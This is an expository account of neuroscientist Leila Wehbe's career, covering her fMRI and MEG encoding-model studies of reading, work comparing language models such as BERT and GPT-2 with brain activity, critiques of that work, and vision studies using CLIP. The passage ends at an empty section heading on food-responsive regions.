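# Leila Wehbe's career in neuroscience and machine learning

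## Training with Tom Mitchell and Jack Gallant

Leila Wehbe is a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning who studies how the human brain represents meaning. She predicts recordings of brain activity from the text, images or film a person takes in. In summer 2026 she moved from Carnegie Mellon University to Stanford, where she is an associate professor of biomedical data science and of neurology and neurological sciences, according to *Bridging cognitive neuroscience and AI*, the Stanford Department of Biomedical Data Science's interview with her.

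### Brain recordings and encoding models

Most of this work relies on two ways of recording brain activity from outside the skull. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. Every couple of seconds, the scanner records one value for each voxel, a cube of brain a few millimetres across. Because the blood responds slowly, the signal from a single word lasts about eight seconds, by which time a reader is well into the next sentence. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors in a helmet to measure the magnetic fields that large groups of neurons produce when they fire together. It records these fields without delay, about a thousand times a second, but working out which part of the brain they came from is harder than with fMRI.

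An encoding model links such recordings to what the person was reading, hearing or seeing. The researcher first describes the material as a list of numbers, called features, such as how many letters a word has or whether it is a verb. A regression then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the activity in each voxel. Next, the researcher tests the model's predictions on material kept out of the regression. If the predictions beat chance, activity in that voxel varies with those features or with something that goes along with them. The second possibility is a persistent problem because features of language tend to occur together. For example, long words tend to be rare, and nouns tend to name things.

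### From engineering to Mitchell's group

According to her biography on Carnegie Mellon University's *Leila Wehbe* page, Wehbe interned in the laboratory of the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher at MIT in 2008 and earned a degree in electrical and computer engineering from the American University of Beirut in 2009. She then took her PhD at Carnegie Mellon, in the Machine Learning Department and the Center for the Neural Basis of Cognition. She belonged to the Brain Image Analysis Group, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell led.

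Mitchell's group already had a well-known encoding model of word meaning. In *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*, Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008) scanned nine people as they looked at 60 concrete nouns, each shown six times with a picture. They counted how often each noun occurs near each of 25 verbs, such as "eat", "push" and "run", in a trillion-word collection of text. The model predicts a voxel's activity as a weighted sum of those 25 values, using regression to estimate the weights from the scans. "Celery" scores 0.84 on "eat", so the "eat" pattern contributes heavily to the predicted image for celery.

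The group tested the model by training it on 58 nouns and having it match the two remaining nouns to their scans. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The nine participants' models averaged 77%, and the worst reached 68%. When both nouns came from the same category, such as celery and corn, the average fell to 62%, so much of the success came from distinguishing between categories.

Wehbe's early work in the group was on single words. She co-authored a 2012 MEG study of concrete nouns, led by Gustavo Sudre. In *Connecting Neural Response measurements & Computational Models of language*, Abdou (2022) credits the study with showing that a word's appearance and its meaning can be decoded from the recordings at different times. But people rarely encounter nouns one by one, and her main doctoral project applied the same kind of modelling to a story.

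### A chapter of Harry Potter in the scanner

For that project, Wehbe, Murphy and colleagues had nine people read chapter 9 of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* during fMRI. They described the study in *Simultaneously Uncovering the Patterns of Brain Regions Involved in Different Story Reading Subprocesses* (2014). The chapter's roughly 5,000 words appeared one at a time in the centre of the screen, for half a second each, over 45 minutes. The team discarded one person's data because of artefacts it could not remove, leaving eight readers.

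The team described each word with 195 features. These included simple properties, such as the number of letters, as well as the word's part of speech, its place in the sentence and its grammatical role. The semantic features were based on counts of which words occur together in large collections of online text, as in Mitchell's noun study, but the counts were compressed with a different method. The remaining features covered the plot, recording which character was involved, what physical motion or other action the character performed, what emotion the character felt, and whether the passage was dialogue. The team left out the location of events because it hardly changed during the chapter.

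The scanner took one image every two seconds, in which time four words went by, so the team added up the features of each four words. It then modelled every voxel separately, for every reader separately:

y(v, t) = Σⱼ Σₖ β(v, j, k) · f(j, t − k)

Here y(v, t) is the activity of voxel v in image t, and f(j, t − k) is the value of feature j in the text k images earlier. The sum runs over all 195 features and the four preceding time points (k = 1 to 4). The regression estimates the weights β. Each feature's four weights describe how the voxel responds two, four, six and eight seconds later. Wehbe and her co-authors estimated the shape of this response from the data because it differs between brain regions, whereas many fMRI analyses assume a standard shape. They also tried five and six time points and found no region where the extra ones clearly helped.

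That makes 195 × 4 = 780 weights per voxel. Forty-five minutes at one image every two seconds gives roughly 1,350 images, and each round of training used nine-tenths of them, about 1,215. That is only about 1.5 images per weight, and the images are noisy and consecutive ones overlap because the blood signal lingers. Ordinary regression would still produce an answer, but many of the 780 weights would fit noise, making predictions for new text less accurate.

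The team addressed this with ridge regression, a form of regularised regression that minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. With a single feature x and activity y, the solution is β = Σxy / (Σx² + λ). Setting λ to zero gives ordinary regression, and a large λ pulls the weight towards zero, most strongly for features that rarely occur, because their Σx² is small. The team chose λ separately for each voxel. Noisy voxels ended up with large penalties and almost flat predictions, so they had little influence on later steps, and the team didn't have to select the good voxels by hand.

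For the main test, the team used 20 consecutive images from the part of the chapter it had held out of training. The model predicted the brain activity for the passage the readers had seen and for another passage chosen at random. The team then picked the passage whose prediction was closer to the real recording across all eight readers' voxels together. This method was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

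That figure is modest for the amount of data behind it. Each choice used twenty images, covering 40 seconds and about 80 words, and pooled data from eight people, so the result gives little idea of how well one could tell what a single person is reading. It also cannot be compared directly with the 77% from the noun study, which tested each participant separately. Wehbe and her colleagues put little weight on the exact number. They thought the new finding was that fMRI, though slow, could follow reading at close to normal speed.

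They cared more about the map, which they made by rerunning the test with one type of feature at a time, using only the voxels inside a small cube that they moved across the brain. If grammatical features alone identified the passage better than chance in a cube, they inferred that activity there varies with grammar. Each cube included voxels from all eight readers without averaging them, which allowed for small differences in anatomy.

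Word length was associated with activity in the visual cortex, as expected, which served as a check on the method. The physical motions of characters were associated with a part of the posterior temporal cortex that other studies had linked to seeing bodies move. Dialogue was associated with activity in the language regions and in the right temporo-parietal junction, which earlier research links to thinking about other people's minds. Grammar and word meaning overlapped in many temporal regions on both sides of the brain. Grammar was also associated with a surprisingly large part of the right temporal lobe. Wehbe and her colleagues knew of no earlier report of this on such a scale, and they suggested that coarser measures of grammar had missed it. They also noted that some of their grammatical features indirectly measure effort and working memory, which could involve regions that have no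 special role in language.

The borders on such a map are less reliable than they look. When the team repeated the analysis without first smoothing the images, the general locations held but the boundaries moved a good deal, and the team wrote in the paper of the "fickleness of brain imaging results". The team also had not yet separated the effects of features that occur together.

The study is also limited by its use of only eight readers and one chapter. All eight had read the books or seen the films. They were chosen for this because they started at chapter 9 and needed to know the characters, but it means that the recordings may reflect memories as well as reading. For example, a region in the right posterior temporal lobe distinguished one character from another. Other researchers have linked that region to the identity of faces, so readers who had seen the films may have been remembering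 the actors' faces.

The reading was also only partly natural. People usually read about three words a second, and their eyes skip ahead and jump back. In the scanner, the words appeared at two a second, always in the same spot, and readers couldn't return to a phrase.

Even so, the story model was a large step from the noun study. Mitchell and his co-authors had predicted one averaged image per noun from 25 numbers about its meaning. The story model predicted a continuous recording from text not used in training, and it included spelling, grammar and plot as well as meaning. The team published the Harry Potter recordings and annotations online, and other groups have since used the data to test their own language models.

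### Early neural language models and the timing of reading

fMRI could not show the order of events within a single word, so Wehbe went back to MEG and to the same chapter, this time with Ashish Vaswani and Kevin Knight, two machine translation researchers at the University of Southern California. Vaswani later became first author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Wehbe, Vaswani and colleagues published *Aligning context-based statistical models of language with brain activity during reading* in 2014. Abdou counts it among the earliest comparisons of neural language models with brain activity during a story.

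In the fMRI study, people had designed most of the features. Here they came out of language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next word. The team trained three on 67.5 million words of Harry Potter fan fiction. One was a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of everything before the current word. The update is short enough to write out:

s(t) = φ(D·w(t) + W·s(t − 1))

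The matrix D turns the current word w(t) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the matrix W transforms the old summary s(t − 1). The new summary s(t) combines the two, and the function φ maps each result to the range from 0 to 1. The other two networks used a fixed context of only the last two or the last four words.

Each network supplied three descriptions of every word in the chapter: the context vector from just before the word, the word's embedding, and the probability the network gave the word. The researchers saw these as roughly parallel to how a human reader keeps the story so far in mind, recalls what a word means, and has more trouble fitting in a word that was hard to predict.

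Three people read all 5,176 words in the MEG scanner. The team averaged the signal from each of the helmet's 306 sensors within five windows of a tenth of a second, which gave 1,530 numbers per word. The researchers again tested whether a classifier could identify which of two candidates the person had been reading. Data from single words were too noisy, with accuracy peaking at 60%, so they compared sets of 20 words. They matched the two sets word for word by length so that the classifier could not tell them apart just because longer words fill more of the screen.

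Context vectors gave the best results overall. They became more useful as the word approached and gradually less useful after it appeared, as one would expect if readers update their sense of the context with each word. Embeddings were most useful 300 to 400 milliseconds after the word appeared, and the word's probability was most useful later still. Embeddings peaked earliest at the back of the head, where visual processing starts, and later towards the front. The curves over time were much the same for all three readers.

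In the first tenth of a second after a word appeared, the context vector of the smallest network identified the text with 70% accuracy. Wehbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the brain was still processing the story up to that point. But that network's context is only two words long, so leftover activity from the previous word or two would produce the same result. The recurrent network, whose context includes everything earlier in the chapter, did better than the fixed-context networks, though Wehbe and colleagues call its advantage slight. They also say they cannot make clear causal claims, because they did not control what varied in the text.

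One episode from the project suggests that the match was more than loose. At first, the recurrent network's context vector predicted brain activity best one word too early. The team checked its code and found a bug that returned the vector with a delay. Brain recordings had helped the team find an error in a language model, and the team hoped to use such data to judge and improve the models themselves. Wehbe returned to that idea with Mariya Toneva in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (2019).

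Her thesis, *The Time and Location of Natural Reading Processes in the Brain* (August 2015), combines her fMRI and MEG work. The fMRI work maps where the brain processes visual, grammatical, semantic and narrative information. The MEG work adds the timing. The brain processes each word progressively from back to front, and different properties of the word best explain the activity at each stage. She also argues for statistical tests that do not depend on a model of the data being correct, which matters when successive words and successive brain images are far from independent.

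### Berkeley and the question of context

After finishing her thesis in 2015, Wehbe joined Jack Gallant's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, as a postdoctoral researcher in the Helen Wills Neuroscience Institute. She stayed until she returned to Carnegie Mellon as an assistant professor. Gallant's group also fits encoding models voxel by voxel, but it usually records several hours of data from each of a handful of people and analyses each brain separately.

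Wehbe continued to collaborate with Gallant after leaving Berkeley. *Semantic Representations during Language Comprehension Are Affected by Context*, by Deniz, Tseng and colleagues, appeared in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in April 2023, with Wehbe as third author and Gallant as last. She was at Carnegie Mellon by then, but the scans came from Berkeley, and the paper credits her with contributing to the design, experiments, analysis and writing. It addresses an assumption behind her doctoral work, that a story reveals things about the brain that isolated words do not.

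Four people read words on a screen in four conditions. In one they read whole stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a programme of true personal stories. The other three used material from the same programme with progressively less context: separate sentences, blocks of 114 words with related meanings, and single words in random order. The encoding model described each word by how often it occurs alongside 985 common words. It also included 29 simpler features, such as word length, and used every feature at four time delays. This gave 4,056 weights per voxel, five times as many as in the Harry Potter study. A version of ridge regression with a separate penalty for each group of features kept the weights small.

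The first number in each table cell is the count of voxels that responded reliably when the same material was repeated. The second is the count of voxels whose activity the word-meaning features could predict. The counts come from separate statistical tests, so the second can exceed the first.

| Reader | Single words | Related words | Sentences | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 / 0 | 324 / 708 | 4,225 / 1,566 | 7,622 / 4,745 |
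| 2 | 1,198 / 0 | 1,613 / 0 | 11,697 / 2,581 | 8,062 / 7,355 |
| 3 | 0 / 0 | 1,201 / 0 | 2,359 / 0 | 7,059 / 7,786 |
| 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 7,251 / 0 | 2,931 / 1,757 |

Signal quality explains part of the difference. Random words are dull, so attention drifts, and a noisy recording leaves a model little to predict. But noise cannot explain the fourth reader's results. Sentences gave that person more than twice as many reliable voxels as stories did, yet the meaning features predicted none of them. In the two readers for whom a comparison was possible, voxels that responded to meaning in both sentences and stories also changed which meanings they responded to. The correlation between the two sets of weights averaged only about 0.3.

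The zeros for single words need not contradict Mitchell's noun study, where isolated nouns gave 77%, because the tests were very different. Mitchell and colleagues showed each noun six times with a picture, averaged the scans, and compared patterns across the 500 most stable voxels. Deniz and colleagues showed words without pictures and tested each voxel separately for significance, which is a much harder test to pass. The brain may still represent the meaning of a single word, but detecting it may require a lot of repetition and averaging.

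The conditions differed in timing as well as context. Words in the stories and sentences kept the rhythm of the original speaker, while words in the other two conditions appeared on a fixed schedule based on their length. Four readers are also very few for a claim about brains in general, particularly when they differ as much as these did. In all four, though, stories produced more meaning-related voxels than any other condition. When the same people read stories, models that the team had fitted to single words or blocks of related words predicted activity only in scattered voxels, whereas those fitted to sentences predicted it in parts of the temporal, parietal and prefrontal cortex.

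## Language models and the brain: work with Mariya Toneva and others

The networks that Wehbe trained on Harry Potter fan fiction in 2014 were small. By 2019, much larger language models were breaking records in translation and other tasks. Their designers had not built in any rules of language, and it was unclear what the numbers inside the models represented. Wehbe and Mariya Toneva, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, proposed using brain recordings to find out. Their measure, now called brain alignment, is how well a model's representations predict the brain activity of people reading or hearing the same words. The term is unrelated to "alignment" in the sense of making AI follow human intentions.

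### Four models and one chapter

*Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* compares four models from 2018 and 2019 that newer ones have since replaced. ELMo is a recurrent network with two main layers. BERT is a transformer with 12 layers. Each layer rebuilds the representation of every word as a weighted mix of the words around it, and the weights are called attention. Transformer-XL has 19 layers and carries information from one stretch of text to the next, so it can use a longer context. The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) averages the words of a passage and turns the result into a single list of numbers.

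Toneva and Wehbe used the fMRI and MEG recordings from the 2014 Harry Potter studies. For each word, they fed a model the most recent k words and extracted the representation at one layer, which let them vary the context length k and the layer separately. For fMRI, they averaged the representations of the words shown during each image, then used ridge regression with the same four time delays as in 2014 to predict each voxel's activity from these averages.

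As in the 2014 fMRI study, the test was to match 20 consecutive held-out images to the right passage rather than a random one. Toneva and Wehbe repeated this test around every voxel, using only that voxel and its near neighbours on the surface of the cortex, to produce a map of accuracies. For MEG, they compared sets of 20 words at each sensor location and each 25-millisecond step.

Such a map helps interpret a model only if researchers already know something about the brain regions on it. Toneva and Wehbe relied on a 2011 listening experiment by Lerner and colleagues, which found that some language regions respond consistently across people even to disconnected words, while others do so only for sentences or paragraphs.

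The representation of the latest word alone predicted activity mostly in the regions that respond to disconnected words. The ten-word representations from ELMo, BERT and Transformer-XL still predicted almost all of that activity, and also predicted activity in parts of the regions that need sentences to respond. The ten-word representation from USE predicted much less, perhaps because averaging is a crude way to combine words.

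For contexts longer than 15 words, the middle layers predicted brain activity best. The deepest layers improved sharply as the context grew towards ten words and then got worse. Only Transformer-XL kept improving as the context grew. Toneva and Wehbe warn against using such scores to rank models, since two models may organise the same information differently. They therefore changed one thing at a time within each model.

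Later research supports the middle-layer result. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023 and concluded that the evidence still favours intermediate layers. Some of these studies used much newer models, such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1.

### Changing a model to fit the brain

Toneva and Wehbe also altered BERT by replacing the learned attention with uniform attention, one layer at a time, so that every word in the context counted equally. They expected this to worsen the predictions of brain activity. It did in the deeper layers, except the last, but in layers 1 to 6 it improved the predictions for contexts of up to 25 words.

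They then checked whether the altered BERT was also better at language. The test hid one word of a sentence, such as "is" in "the game that the guard hates is bad", and compared the scores BERT gave to "is" and "are". It covered 13 types of sentence, and the table gives the percentage of correct choices for four of them.

| Sentence type | Unaltered BERT | Layer 1 uniform | Layer 2 uniform | Layer 5 uniform | Layer 6 uniform |
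|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb after a prepositional phrase | 85 | 86 | 93 | 80 | 88 |
| Verb after an object relative clause | 89 | 87 | 91 | 83 | 92 |
| Verb inside an object relative clause without "that" | 79 | 83 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Reflexive pronoun after a relative clause | 80 | 79 | 84 | 66 | 79 |

Toneva and Wehbe report that the altered models did significantly better than the original on 8 of the 13 types and about equally well on four others. The 8 include every type on which at least one of three versions, with layer 1, 2 or 6 altered, beat the original, and no single version did so on more than four. With layer 5 altered, BERT scored below the original on 11 of the 13 types, even though the change had improved that layer's brain predictions. The link between brain alignment and grammatical skill is therefore loose, though layer 11 offers some support for it. Uniform attention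 harmed brain predictions most in that layer, and altering it left accuracy the same or worse on 12 of the 13 types.

NeurIPS (2019) accepted the paper and posted a meta-review, in which the reviewer recommended acceptance but objected that finding correlations with the brain does not explain how a network works. The reviewer also questioned whether the authors had "improved" BERT, since they had not tested it on the standard tasks its designers had used.

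In *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) did run those tasks, on a BERT they had changed in a different way, by training it further (fine-tuning it) to predict brain recordings. BERT received the 20 words leading up to each fMRI image, and an added layer used its summary of them to predict the activity in every voxel. The team then used the prediction errors to adjust all of BERT's weights. For comparison, they also trained the added layer alone, leaving BERT unchanged. The recordings came from nine people who read the same chapter during fMRI and eight who read it during MEG.

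Fine-tuning improved the fMRI predictions, mostly in language regions. Some of the improvement carried over between people. When the team tuned BERT on the reader whose activity was easiest to predict, froze it, and fitted only the added layer to each of the others, it still did better than ordinary BERT. Training on MEG before fMRI slightly improved predictions for some readers, but for others it made no difference or made them worse. A single model trained on everyone at once did better than ordinary BERT, but not better than models tuned to each person.

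On GLUE, a standard set of nine language tasks, the version trained on MEG and then fMRI scored slightly higher than ordinary BERT on eight. The largest gain, from 61.0 to 65.4, was on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Schwartz and colleagues claim only that the tuning did not harm performance, which seems right for gains this small. Later attempts have not settled whether such tuning helps. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study of moral reasoning in which tuning on fMRI did not consistently improve either brain alignment or task performance.

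### Meaning beyond single words

A language model layer that predicts activity in a brain region contains many kinds of information, any of which could explain the prediction. ELMo's representation of a context, for example, contains a lot of information about the individual words in it. In *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals new aspects of meaning composition*, Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe (2022) wanted to isolate the meaning that appears only when words combine, which they call supra-word meaning. "Mary finished the apple" suggests eating, for instance, though no word in it means that.

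Their method was to subtract whatever the single words could account for:

r(t) = c(t − 1) − ĝ(w(t − 24), …, w(t))

Here c(t − 1) is ELMo's representation of the context just before word t, and each w is the representation of one word on its own. The function ĝ is a ridge regression that predicts the context representation from the 25 separate words. The remainder, r(t), stands for supra-word meaning, and the team used it to predict the brain recordings.

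In fMRI, the full context representation predicted activity in all eight language and meaning regions the team examined. The remainder did so only in the anterior and posterior temporal lobes, on both sides of the brain. The posterior result was surprising because, in some theories, that region mainly stores word meanings. The finding held when the team replaced ELMo with GPT-2, and in six people who watched the film *Hidden Figures*. The team found no such effect in the left inferior frontal gyrus, which is the hub for integrating context in one of those theories, but notes that the data may have been too weak to show one.

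In MEG, the remainder did not predict activity at any sensor or time, although the full context representation predicted activity throughout. Single words were much better predictors than the remainder, and information specific to the previous word still predicted activity during the first 350 milliseconds of the next. Context vectors gave the best results in the 2014 MEG study, but they contain a good deal of information about the last few words, and MEG may have been detecting mostly that information.

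Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe suggest a physical reason for the difference. MEG mainly detects large groups of pyramidal neurons firing in step. The brain may produce this kind of activity when it fits a new word into a sentence, but hold on to the combined meaning through activity that is out of step, which would still use oxygen and so appear in fMRI. The researchers think it less likely that the signal is too spread out for MEG, because it covers 5 to 10% of the cortical voxels and lies largely in the folds of the cortex, where MEG is sensitive.

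That explanation remains a hypothesis. The MEG result comes from eight readers and one person who listened to 70 minutes of stories, and the team accepts that noise or the experimental set-up could have hidden an effect. The subtraction also removes only what a linear map can predict from the single words, so some information about individual words may remain in r(t).

Another ambiguity arises when the same representation predicts activity in two brain regions. One region might respond to grammar and the other to meaning, and a rich enough model would predict both. Toneva, Williams and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* with two kinds of cell in the retina. The same small light in the middle of their shared field of view makes one fire more and the other less.

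The team, which included Wehbe, proposed two further measurements. Zone generalisation is the correlation between the activity predicted for region i and the real activity in region j:

corr(Ŷᵢ, Yⱼ)

If the first measurement is high, the features in the model affect both regions in a similar way. But the model may have missed something, so the second measurement, zone residuals, does not use it. For each person, this method removes from region i's activity everything that region j's activity can predict. It then tests whether the remainder rises and falls together in different people watching the same film. If it does, something in the film must be driving region i and not region j.

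The team applied both measurements to 90 people who watched an hour of short clips and to the six viewers of *Hidden Figures*. ELMo predicted activity in 34 language regions in both groups. These included the left posterior temporal gyrus and the left angular gyrus, but the two responded differently to the features ELMo captures. The left and right posterior temporal gyri responded similarly. The anterior and posterior parts of the left temporal lobe shared some responses but also differed in ways that ELMo did not capture.

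These patterns agreed across the two groups, which had watched different films in different countries. However, the cut-offs between "high" and "low" came from simulations, and the residual measure became unstable with fewer than five people, so six is close to the minimum.

### Where the predictions fail

In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues, again including Wehbe, studied the prediction errors instead. They used GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict MEG recordings word by word. Eight people had read chapter 9 of the Harry Potter book, four had read chapter 10, and one more person had listened to six stories from *The Moth*.

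The team ranked the sentences by average prediction error. They then gave samples from the 100 worst-predicted and 100 well-predicted sentences to another language model, GPT-3, to generate possible differences between the two sets, and used a third model to check these proposals on held-out sentences. For the Harry Potter data, the leading proposals included emotional intensity, conflict between characters and body language. The team grouped these into social-emotional understanding and physical common sense.

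Ten people then judged which of two sentences fitted a proposal better. They chose the badly predicted sentences more often for the ten best proposals than for the ten worst (p = 0.024).

The evidence does not fit neatly under the two headings. "Complex sentence structures or grammar" tied for first place on the Harry Potter list but belongs under neither. For the *Moth* stories, only one of the ten best proposals reached the usual level of statistical significance, and it concerned fiction and exaggeration. The error measure also does not adjust for the strength of a brain response, so emotional passages could produce larger errors simply because they produce larger responses.

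A second experiment gives better support. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 XL on 33,400 questions about feelings and social situations, and another on 16,100 questions about everyday physical tasks. Both copies predicted the readers' MEG better than the original at most sensors, from about 50 to 300 milliseconds after a word appeared. The socially tuned copy improved most on words that human raters had marked as social, and the physically tuned copy on words marked as physical. Neither copy had become noticeably better at predicting text in general, so that does not explain the gains. All the material was narrative, though, and newer models may fail in different areas.

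### How much of the match is about language

The main objection to this field is that a high brain alignment score can have trivial causes. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues re-examined three well-known datasets, none of them Wehbe's. Earlier studies had shuffled these data before dividing them into training and test sets. fMRI images taken close together in time look alike because the blood signal lingers, so shuffling leaves many test images with a near-copy in the training set.

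To show how much this matters, they built a model that had no information about words and assigned similar numbers to nearby moments in a passage and unrelated numbers to different passages. On shuffled data from people reading short passages, it beat GPT-2 XL in both experiments and accounted for 82% of the variation that GPT-2 XL explained in one and 63% in the other. When the team instead kept each passage whole, the ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers almost reversed, and GPT-2 XL did no better than chance on a second fMRI dataset, of people listening to stories.

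Simple features explained much of what was left in the passage-reading data. An untrained GPT-2 XL predicted nothing beyond what sentence length and position in the passage already predicted. Those two features, plus fixed word representations that ignore context, accounted for 81% and 90% of the variation the trained model explained in the two experiments. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between simple and complex features may be larger in datasets with many hours of recording per person.

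Shuffling does not seem to be a problem in most of Wehbe's studies. Schwartz and colleagues tested on a separate scanner run, as did Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe, who also discarded images between the training and test data. Toneva, Williams and colleagues held out whole scans, and Zhou and colleagues used continuous blocks. In 2019, Toneva and Wehbe used four-fold cross-validation on a chapter recorded in four runs, but did not say how they divided the data.

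The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, in *Open reviews* (2025), makes a similar point about the critics' follow-up paper. He agrees that researchers should basically never shuffle such data, but his spot-check suggested that most published studies had avoided it. He also thinks the three datasets are unusual and warns against judging the whole field by their flaws.

The argument about simple features is harder to dismiss. Toneva and Wehbe noted that in their 2019 comparison of four models, part of each long-context score probably came from the most recent words. Schwartz and colleagues did not test whether the information BERT gained from fine-tuning was mainly about a feature as simple as word length.

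But Wehbe's group had been working on this problem before the critics published. Its attempts included the subtraction of single words in 2022 and a 2021 fMRI study of grammar by Aniketh Reddy and Wehbe. Feghhi and colleagues cite the 2021 study as a model for their own approach, which starts with simple features and adds more complex ones step by step.

Fodor (2025), in *How well do language models describe the brain?*, included the Harry Potter recordings in an independent reanalysis of six fMRI datasets with 74 participants. He split the stories into separate sentences to reduce the effect of the lingering signal, and every model he tried still matched every dataset better than chance. Large language models usually did better than older, fixed word representations, but the advantage was modest and varied between datasets. The match therefore looks real, but the case that it depends on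 sophisticated processing of context is weaker.

James Fodor has since joined Carnegie Mellon and taken up the question with Wehbe. In a 2026 conference poster, *Decomposing the neural correlates of language*, they analysed existing fMRI recordings of three people who each listened to 80 autobiographical stories, about twenty hours of audio. The recordings contain far more data per person than the datasets Feghhi and colleagues examined. The language features they tested explained only part of the variance in the recorded activity. Features of individual words, including which sense of a word applied, accounted for about 60% of that explained variance. Grammar and semantic roles, such as who did what to whom, accounted for 30%, and the wider context of the story for the remaining 10%.

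Fodor and Wehbe also report in the poster that actions, body parts, social interaction and numerical quantity each have their own areas across the cortex. They argue that the core language areas first extract such features from the words, and that a wider set of frontal, parietal and cingulate regions then helps represent what the words mean in context.

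## Vision, film and movement: work with Michael Tarr and others

An encoding model for pictures works like one for stories, but uses image features instead of word features. Wehbe has done most of her vision research with Michael Tarr, a vision scientist at Carnegie Mellon. Their early studies together used networks that computer vision researchers had trained for their own purposes.

Researchers usually predicted activity in visual cortex with networks trained to name the objects in photographs. These networks predict it well, but naming objects draws on colour, texture, shape and depth at once, so a good prediction reveals little about which of these a brain region responds to.

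### Twenty-one visual tasks

In *Neural Taskonomy* (2019), Wang, Tarr and Wehbe used 21 networks, each trained on a different visual task. The networks came from Taskonomy, a project that measured how well a network trained on one task can be reused for another. Some tasks concern the flat image, such as finding edges. Others concern three-dimensional space, such as estimating the distance to each surface, and a few concern meaning, such as naming the type of scene. Every network reduced an image to 2,048 values, so no task had the advantage of more values.

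The brain recordings came from BOLD5000, a public fMRI dataset. Three people had looked at 4,916 photographs, about one every ten seconds, and pressed a button to show how much they liked each. Aria Wang, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, and her co-authors fitted a separate ridge regression for each task and voxel.

Features from the three-dimensional tasks predicted activity in scene-responsive regions far better than features from the two-dimensional tasks. Both sets predicted activity about equally well in early visual cortex, where processing of the image begins. Object and scene classification gave the best predictions in every region tested. The team also grouped the tasks by which voxels they predicted. The resulting clusters of two-dimensional, three-dimensional and semantic tasks were roughly the same as those the Taskonomy project had found by reusing networks trained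 on one task for another.

The signal behind these results was weak, because each recording came from a single viewing of a photograph. Even when the team predicted one person's activity from the other two people's, the correlation averaged only about 0.1 across voxels, many of which did not respond to the pictures. The Taskonomy networks had also been trained only on indoor scenes and worked less well on the outdoor photographs in BOLD5000. NeurIPS accepted the paper, though the meta-reviewer called the results "not particularly clear/definitive or surprising". Wang and colleagues thought it premature to claim any new functional areas.

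### Captions or more pictures

Wang, Tarr and Wehbe then published a larger study with Kendrick Kay and Thomas Naselaris in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. Its title attributes better models of high-level visual cortex to training with language and a large, varied set of images. High-level visual cortex responds to things like faces, bodies and places rather than to simple edges.

The recordings came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes in a high-field fMRI scanner. They saw each photograph up to three times, so researchers could average the responses to reduce the noise that had limited the 2019 study. About 1,000 of the photographs were the same for everyone.

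The network of most interest was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with captions. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and caption belong together and different when they do not. A conventional network such as ResNet learns only to label an image, for example as "dog". A caption might add that a man is throwing the dog a ball, so representing how the things in a picture relate to each other can help CLIP match images to captions.

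In a short conference talk, *Image embeddings informed by natural language improve predictions and understanding*, Wang (2021) reported early results showing that CLIP predicted high-level visual cortex better than ResNet, the older image classifier AlexNet, or the language model BERT. CLIP's predictions reached a correlation of 0.86 with the recordings and accounted for up to 75% of the variance, though these peak values do not describe high-level visual cortex as a whole. Wang also reported that differences in network architecture did not explain the improvement.

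CLIP could be a better model of the brain simply because it was trained on more images. *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, a study of how people react emotionally to pictures, points out that CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, whereas the usual image classifiers learn from about 1.1 million images.

To test this, the 2023 study compared a CLIP-style network with one that had learned from the same images without captions or labels. According to *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the advantage of captions shrank once the images were the same. The remaining advantage was mainly in the extrastriate body area, which responds to bodies, and the fusiform face area, on both sides of the brain. It may arise because captions often describe how people in the photographs interact. The size and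 variety of the training images therefore seem to explain a good part of CLIP's lead, and captions add an advantage in more limited areas of the brain.

Even that local benefit does not necessarily mean that language shapes human vision. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) used the same 1,000 photographs to study four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset and six macaques, which have no language. In human high-level visual cortex, networks trained on images alone and networks trained with captions had the same average score, 0.365. In the macaques, the image-only networks scored slightly higher, 0.441 against 0.415. Language models that received only the captions also did well in both species. Conwell and colleagues suggest that descriptions of the world reflect its visual structure, which a brain or a network can also learn from visual input.

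Their averages cover a wide stretch of cortex, though, and could hide a benefit confined to a small area. They too found that language models did slightly better around the extrastriate body area, in the part of the human response that macaques did not share.

Chen and colleagues have the most direct evidence that language matters. They studied 33 stroke patients. The more damage a patient had to the connection between visual cortex and a language region in the left angular gyrus, the less their visual activity resembled CLIP's representations and the more it resembled those of a network trained without language. Differences in training data cannot explain this pattern, since every patient was compared with the same networks. The result is still a correlation in a small group, and strokes rarely damage only one connection.

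*High-level visual representations in the human brain* (2025) is also evidence that the amount of training data alone doesn't explain how well a model matches the brain. Its networks, trained to turn images into a language model's representations of their captions, matched the brain better than many leading models trained on far more data. But in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues found that many networks predict the brain about equally well despite representing images differently. They suggested that the standard methods for linking models to brains may be too flexible. If so, small differences in score are a poor guide to what the brain is doing.

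### Regions that respond to food

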